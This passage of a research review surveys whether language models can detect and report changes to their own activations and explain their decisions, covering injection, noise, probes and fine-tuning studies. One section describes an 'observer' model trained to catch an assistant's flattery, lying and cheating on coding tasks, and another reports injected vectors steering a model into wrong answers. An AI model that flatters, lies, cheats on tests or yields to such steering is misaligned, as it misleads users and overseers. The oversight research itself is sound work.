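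After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a small fraction of the total, a probe of the model's activations found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the same as chance. In the released base model, the probe's accuracy was barely higher, at 99.1%, but the model's own accuracy had risen to 89.6%. The model had learned, without any post-training, to report information that its activations had contained since early in training.

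The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so this improvement did not require a larger model. Training computation did increase, however, so the result is an effect of scale only if scale means training computation rather than parameter count.

Even before the model was trained, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. At half the injection strength, the probe found it 30.5% of the time in the untrained 32-billion-parameter model and 27.6% in an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so size made little difference. The altered sentence leaves a trace because attention passes information from each sentence to later positions in the text. When Rubin and colleagues blocked attention from the altered sentence in a related experiment, the trace disappeared from those later positions.

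They also tested three networks with random weights and gave them no question to answer. With a stronger injection, probes located the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. An untrained network has no self-knowledge, so a successful probe is not evidence of it. Rubin and colleagues argue that locating an altered sentence may also take less ability than it seems to, because the information is so easy to extract. A model that can locate the sentence may still be unable to explain its reasoning.

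The model's accuracy depended heavily on which layer the researchers injected into. The 89.6% came from layer 0, which they chose because the released model answered best there. When they injected at layer 6 with the same relative strength, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. Testing only layer 6 would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to report.

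### Disturbances without a meaning

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used disturbances that don't stand for any concept. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero and scales up the rest. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation. Neither favours a particular word, so a model can't succeed just by saying a word that the disturbance made more likely.

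Researchers tested eight models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters. Each model read two sentences, one of which the researchers had disturbed, and had to say which one it was. At suitable strengths of disturbance, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. At moderate strengths, the models could also still say which sentence was about animals, whichever one the researchers had disturbed, so they weren't simply picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

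In a second test, the models read one sentence and answered whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. With the strongest disturbances that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for noise. The three models that did worst were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B, so larger models were not consistently better.

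In a third test, models had to identify whether the disturbance was dropout or noise. Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3.8 27B were the only models whose accuracy rose with the strength of both disturbances. Size could explain why the smaller Qwen 3 14B did not show this pattern, but three models from other families with 31 to 36 billion parameters did not show it either. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily tell the two disturbances apart. Connecting the difference to the words "dropout" and "noise" is harder.

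They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at different stages of training. Its accuracy at picking the disturbed sentence stayed near chance for most of pretraining and rose in the last saved copies. Much earlier copies could already answer simple questions about the two sentences, so the model wasn't just learning how to answer a question with two options. The delay could be partly an artefact, because the researchers had chosen the disturbance strengths to suit the finished model. But Rubin and colleagues studied a closely related model and also found that reporting improved late in training.

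### How both results can be right

Ferrara found that models could not report a change, while models in the other two studies could often locate one. The same model can show both results. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked the OLMo 3.1 base model whether they had disturbed a sentence, it did no better than chance, but when given a pair of sentences, it almost always picked the disturbed one.

A model needs a cutoff to answer a yes-or-no question, but it can choose between two sentences just by comparing them. Suppose each sentence produces an internal score that varies from case to case, and a disturbance raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations. If the model picks the higher-scoring sentence from a pair with one disturbed and one undisturbed sentence, it will be right 86% of the time. If it uses the same scores to answer yes or no, but says yes only when a score is at least 5 standard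 deviations above the normal average, it will say yes to about one disturbed sentence in 4,300 and almost never to an undisturbed one. Its yes-or-no answers will then have an AUROC of 0.5001, where chance is 0.5.

Post-training can move the cutoff for answering yes. After preference training, OLMo 3.1 answered yes less often both when asked about a disturbance and when asked questions it had no way of answering, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the model had become less likely to answer yes when uncertain, but no less sensitive to the disturbance.

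Ferrara's test was also harder in other ways. Ferrara usually altered a single layer, while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer. Rubin and colleagues altered one layer but added a vector four times as long as a typical activation. Models in those two studies only had to choose a letter or digit, while Ferrara's had to write a reply in a set format. Ferrara did ask models where a change had happened, but they had to answer with a layer number, which requires knowledge of the network's structure that locating a sentence does not. The models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 altered runs.

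Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B, and so did Fornasiere and colleagues. The model did slightly worse than chance in Ferrara's study, though on only 56 pairs, and picked the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time in the other. Its size was the same in both, so the difference must come from how it was altered and what it was asked. Ferrara's result therefore doesn't show that 8 billion parameters are too few for any self-report, nor does success at locating sentences show that a model can report every kind of change.

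### Does a larger model lose less of the information?

If small models already have the information, size might still help them express it. *Don't Ask* tested this with ordinary conversations instead of artificial disturbances. It used probes to track four states, such as how happy or focused a model seemed, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then asked each model to rate the same states from 0 to 9.

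The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive link, a probe reading taken before the question accounted for an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for a reading taken just as the model began its answer. Asking the question shifted the activations, and the rating mostly reflected their state afterwards. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the state before the question than smaller models' ratings. The probes may have measured the emotion a reply expressed rather than a separate internal state, but a rating that can't track that emotion is still a poor self-report.

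Larger models can also lose information on the way to the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the final two or three of the model's 64 layers. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed a similar drop.

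Size may matter more when the information is missing. On the ant task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's margin was barely better than chance, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model's margin reached an AUROC of 0.80. The larger model could apparently compute more of the ant's route, so it had more information to report.

Explaining a decision may be more like the ant task than like locating a disturbed sentence. It can require knowing what the model would have said to a slightly different question, as with the word "greyish" above. The model doesn't need to work this out to answer the original question, so its activations may not contain it. If they don't, neither a new cutoff nor a probe could recover the explanation without extra computation by the model. None of these studies used probes to look for the reasons behind a model's ordinary decisions, so it is unclear whether small models lack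 those reasons or just fail to state them.

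## Can small models be trained to explain themselves?

If a small model has information about itself that it doesn't report, training might teach it to report that information. Ferrara's fine-tuned copy of Qwen 2.5 7B learned to report one kind of alteration without error, so this is possible for at least one task. It is less clear how small a model can be and still learn this, or how closely the learned skill is related to explaining behaviour.

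### Teaching a 1-billion-parameter model to find an altered sentence

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the ten-sentence test described earlier. For each training example, they injected a concept while the model read one of the sentences. They then adjusted the model to give a higher probability to that sentence's number:

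loss = −log p(correct number | prompt)

The researchers trained the models for three passes of 1,000 examples each and reported the pass that worked best. They tested the models on new concepts but took the sentences from the same pool of 100 used in training.

The table shows average scores over all tested layers and strengths. Guessing would score 10% at locating the altered sentence and 50% on the strength-comparison test. The last two columns show results for the strength-comparison test, which the models were never trained on.

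| Model | Locating, before (%) | Locating, after (%) | Comparing, before (%) | Comparing, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6 | 60.6 | 30.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3B | 14.4 | 34.7 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B | 16.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 48.1 |

A model with 1 billion parameters can learn to locate an injection. At the best setting, its accuracy rose from 15.4% to 100%. Two details of the training mattered a lot. The smallest model's average accuracy reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected at the same layer instead of choosing among six, and 14.9% when they injected random noise instead of concepts.

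The paper says that the skill transfers to comparing strengths, citing a rise in the smallest model's accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%. Those figures come from a different version of the training, in which the model also learned to name the concept. In both versions, the model went from systematically wrong to roughly chance accuracy. The average may hide some real transfer, because accuracy in the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%. The larger models gained little on this task.

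Surprisingly, the trained 1-billion-parameter model beat the trained 8-billion-parameter one by 32 points. This may be partly because the researchers injected only at layers 0 to 15 during training. That range covers all 16 layers of the smallest model but only half of the largest model's 32, and the test covered every layer. If the trained 8-billion-parameter model could only guess when the injection was at a later layer, its overall average of 28.3% would imply about 44% at the layers used in training, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

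The rest could come from the training settings, which were the same for all three models and may have suited the smallest one best. Something also seems to have gone wrong in some of the 8-billion-parameter runs. An appendix reports that this model scored 10.0% on both tasks after training on noise, although random guessing would score 50% on one of them. The main table instead repeats the model's scores from before training. These results are therefore weak evidence that small models learn the task better than large ones.

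The trained model's answers depend on its activations, so they count as introspection in the broad sense used above. But the model only has to give a number, not explain why it did something. It may just have learned to read the easily found trace that Rubin and colleagues detected even in untrained networks.

### Training models to name the injected concept

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) set a harder task in *Steering Awareness*. They trained seven models to say whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. The training used 500 concepts, and the tests used 121 others.

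| Model | Detected before training (%) | Detected after training (%) | Named the concept after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, the larger model detected more injections. But Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, detected more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama and named more concepts than any other model. The smaller Llama's score may also be too low, since it detected 88% of injections at about the same depth in a separate experiment.

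The skill was narrow. Researchers can calculate a vector for "London" in several ways, and the training used only one. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, but at most 9% of those that didn't. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to recognise certain directions rather than to detect anything unusual in its activations.

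The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of maths word problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though weakening the adapter by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Detecting an injection did not help a model resist it either. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time, compared with 14.1% before training.

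### Can a model describe its own computations?

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to explanation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing research tools to find facts about a model, then trained models to state those facts in words.

Their main task was to describe what a direction in the model's activations stands for. If a direction is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The researchers gave the explaining model the direction itself, inserted into the prompt as if it were a word. To score a description, they had another model use it to predict where in a text the direction would be active:

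score = 100 × correlation(actual activity, activity predicted from the description)

All the explainers in the table described Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on individual features, which are directions that an automated method picked out. The last two columns show whether they could also explain complete activations and the difference between two activations.

| Explainer | New features | Complete activations | Differences |
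|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter model explained itself better than the 70-billion-parameter model explained it. The smaller model also learned quickly, reaching 71% of its final score on one measure with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score.

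Some of this advantage comes from format. The 70-billion-parameter model uses longer lists of activations, so it needs a converter to read the smaller model's. When Li and colleagues first trained the converter to match the two models' activations (the "aligned" row), the larger model did as well as the smaller one on new features, but not on the other two tests. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target on all three tests. Song and colleagues similarly found that a nearly identical model can predict a model as well as the model predicts itself.

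The 70-billion-parameter model explained only the smaller model, so the result also does not show that small models explain themselves better than large ones do.

In the second task, the researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. Qwen 3 8B predicted its own results correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B predicting Qwen's. Llama predicted its own results correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen predicting Llama's. Before training, neither model scored above about 5% on itself.

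Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage isn't just due to general ability. Format can't fully explain it either. Without the replacement activations, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%, in each case higher than the other model scored when given them. A simpler possible explanation is that each model makes the same factual errors when predicting its answers as when giving them. A model that has learned the wrong capital for a country will predict that it gives that wrong answer.

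The third task was the closest to explaining a decision. The model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer then had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

| Model being explained | Qwen 3 8B as explainer (%) | Llama 3.1 8B as explainer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 18.2 |

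Here Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues still see evidence of privileged access, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. That comparison is weaker than the usual one, since one model's answers may be easier to predict. Training helped Qwen a great deal. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 0.4% of cases. Llama did slightly worse after training.

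### The explainer changes, but its target doesn't

A further problem is that the trained model describes itself as it was before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took their correct answers from the original model, then fine-tuned a copy to give those answers. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but consider it more useful to explain the original model.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the training also changed that behaviour. Testing the predictions against the old behaviour therefore overstates the models' self-knowledge. On a set of questions about discrimination, the models' self-reports improved partly because their behaviour had become more like that of other models.

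Injection experiments avoid this problem, because the researcher knows which sentence was altered however much the model has changed.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested how much the problem matters in practice. It gave Qwen 3.6 27B a separate "observer" role, which shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about it. The researchers trained the observer to predict the assistant's behaviour and infer hidden instructions from its replies, and trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour. The observer then had to spot problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.907 on the original assistant's conversations and 0.899 on the retrained assistant's, so retraining the assistant made little difference to detection in this case.

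Asking the original assistant directly gave 0.776. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helped. But a more capable outside model scored 0.828 from reading the conversations alone, without that training, and the two larger models may have done poorly for other reasons. The researchers also leave open whether the observer introspects or has just learned a good model of the assistant's behavior.

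### Training an 8-billion-parameter model to explain real mistakes

Hints are an artificial cause of behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for causes of unexpected behaviour in real conversations. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, said that a short function for generating random numbers returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the model got the range wrong in only one of 30 attempts.

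An investigating model, usually Claude Opus, found such cases and ran the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to train Qwen 3 8B in two ways. In the first, Qwen saw its own earlier reply and answered yes or no to whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed this by at most 15. In the second, Qwen learned to write an explanation of what had caused the behaviour.

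Training on yes-or-no questions improved Qwen 3 8B's performance on new conversations and on questions about hints, which it had not been trained on. Its AUROC on the new conversations was within 0.03 of what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same material.

Qwen might only have been copying the judgement of Opus, the much stronger model that ran the investigations. This worry is less serious for the yes-or-no questions, because Opus chose which edits to test but the correct answers came from running Qwen again. The "no" cases were also edits that Opus had thought worth trying, so Qwen couldn't succeed just by learning what Opus found promising. The worry is more serious for the written explanations, because Opus wrote them.

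To avoid the problem, the researchers also had a much larger model, Qwen 3.5 397B, investigate itself. It improved on the yes-or-no questions too, so a stronger teacher isn't necessary, at least for a model of that size.

Results were less encouraging for written explanations. After this training, the larger model correctly identified whether a hint had influenced its answer 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. This is some evidence that size matters for explaining decisions in words, but the two models also belong to different generations and learned from explanations by different investigators. The trained models' explanations were still unreliable. They helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong.

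Karvonen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the yes-or-no questions about Qwen, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The training had therefore taught Qwen something accurate about itself, but another small model could learn as much from the same data.

### What preference training adds at a fixed size

The studies above trained models directly on self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests whether ordinary post-training has a similar effect. It compares how well versions of a model with the same number of parameters detect an injected thought. The score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, so a model that can't tell whether a thought was injected scores about zero.

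The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored −2.7 points, and the released assistant scored +38.2. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one.

OLMo 3.1 32B allows a closer look, because its developer has published versions from each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good replies, it scored −11.5. After the next stage, preference training, it scored +9.8. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. The method used here, direct preference optimization, minimises

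loss = −log σ(β[log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a reply, and p₀ is the probability a frozen copy assigns to it. The constant β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one.

Macar and colleagues then ran their own versions of this training, using 5,000 pairs from OLMo's general preference data:

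| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Preference training after supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 |
| Preference training on the base model | +8.4 |
| Preference training with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better replies | −13.5 |
| Preference training with "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |

The effect seems to depend on comparing replies, because training the model only to imitate the better replies didn't help. The subject of the data mattered less, since the effect remained when any one subject, such as code, maths or safety, was left out. The researchers found components inside Gemma that push the model towards "no" by default and that an injection can switch off. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, but they don't know how post-training produces it.

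Fornasiere and colleagues found that the OLMo base model can pick out a disturbed sentence from a pair but can't report whether a single sentence was disturbed. Preference training may connect the information the model already has to the yes-or-no answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that supervised fine-tuning can also do this if its examples are of the task itself.

Models generally have more of this ability than they show by default, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found by changing only the prompt. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They also removed the direction associated with refusals from four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Every model improved at its best setting, and the largest improved least.

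### Why did training fail for GPT-3?

For reports on injections, training accounts for more of the differences than size does. Without training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama located an altered sentence 7 points more often than the 1-billion-parameter one. Training raised the smaller model's score by 51 points. It also raised Qwen 2.5 7B's detection rate by 85 points, and the trained 32-billion-parameter version scored only 10 points higher than the trained 7B. Size mattered more for Llama 3, where the trained 70-billion-parameter model scored 44 points higher than the trained 8-billion-parameter one.

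Yet GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, stated its rules only 6% of the time after Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct explanations. It was larger than nearly all the models that succeeded in the studies above, so it probably didn't fail for lack of parameters.

The form of the answer is a more likely explanation for the difference between the Llama and GPT-3 results. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had to give a number, whereas GPT-3 had to compose a complete rule. Training did help GPT-3 when it only had to choose between two written rules. Similarly, Qwen 3 8B learned to answer yes-or-no questions about its behaviour but not to write better explanations of it. Li and colleagues showed that small models can learn to write some descriptions, but a phrase like "city names" is easier to get right than a rule with two conditions and an order.

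GPT-3 also learned from less data, only 500 explanations covering nine types of rule. The smallest training set mentioned above for describing features had about 1,000 examples for each of Llama's 32 layers, or roughly 33,000 in all. Quantity can't fully explain the difference, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama needed at most 3,000 examples to learn its simpler task. Variety may matter more when a model has to write about a type of rule it has never described before.

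Another difference is that Llama described features it had acquired in pretraining, while GPT-3 had to describe rules it had just learned through fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only attached a classifier to GPT-3's last activations, as Sherburn and colleagues suspected, the layers that compose an answer could not have used the rule. The study of fictional characters' preferences described earlier gives this idea some support, because its 14-billion-parameter model reported preferences better when the researchers fine-tuned only the early layers.

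Finally, Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but it was trained on far more text. That may have given it better ways of describing patterns. Post-training is a less convincing explanation, since the Llama model that learned to describe its own features was a base model.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training current models of several sizes on GPT-3's original task, with thousands of explanations covering hundreds of types of rule. They could also vary which layers they fine-tune, to test whether where a model stores a rule affects its ability to state it. If an 8-billion-parameter model then stated new types of rule correctly, GPT-3's failure would be weak evidence about small models in general. If only the larger models succeeded, size would matter for composing explanations even though it isn't needed for detecting injections.
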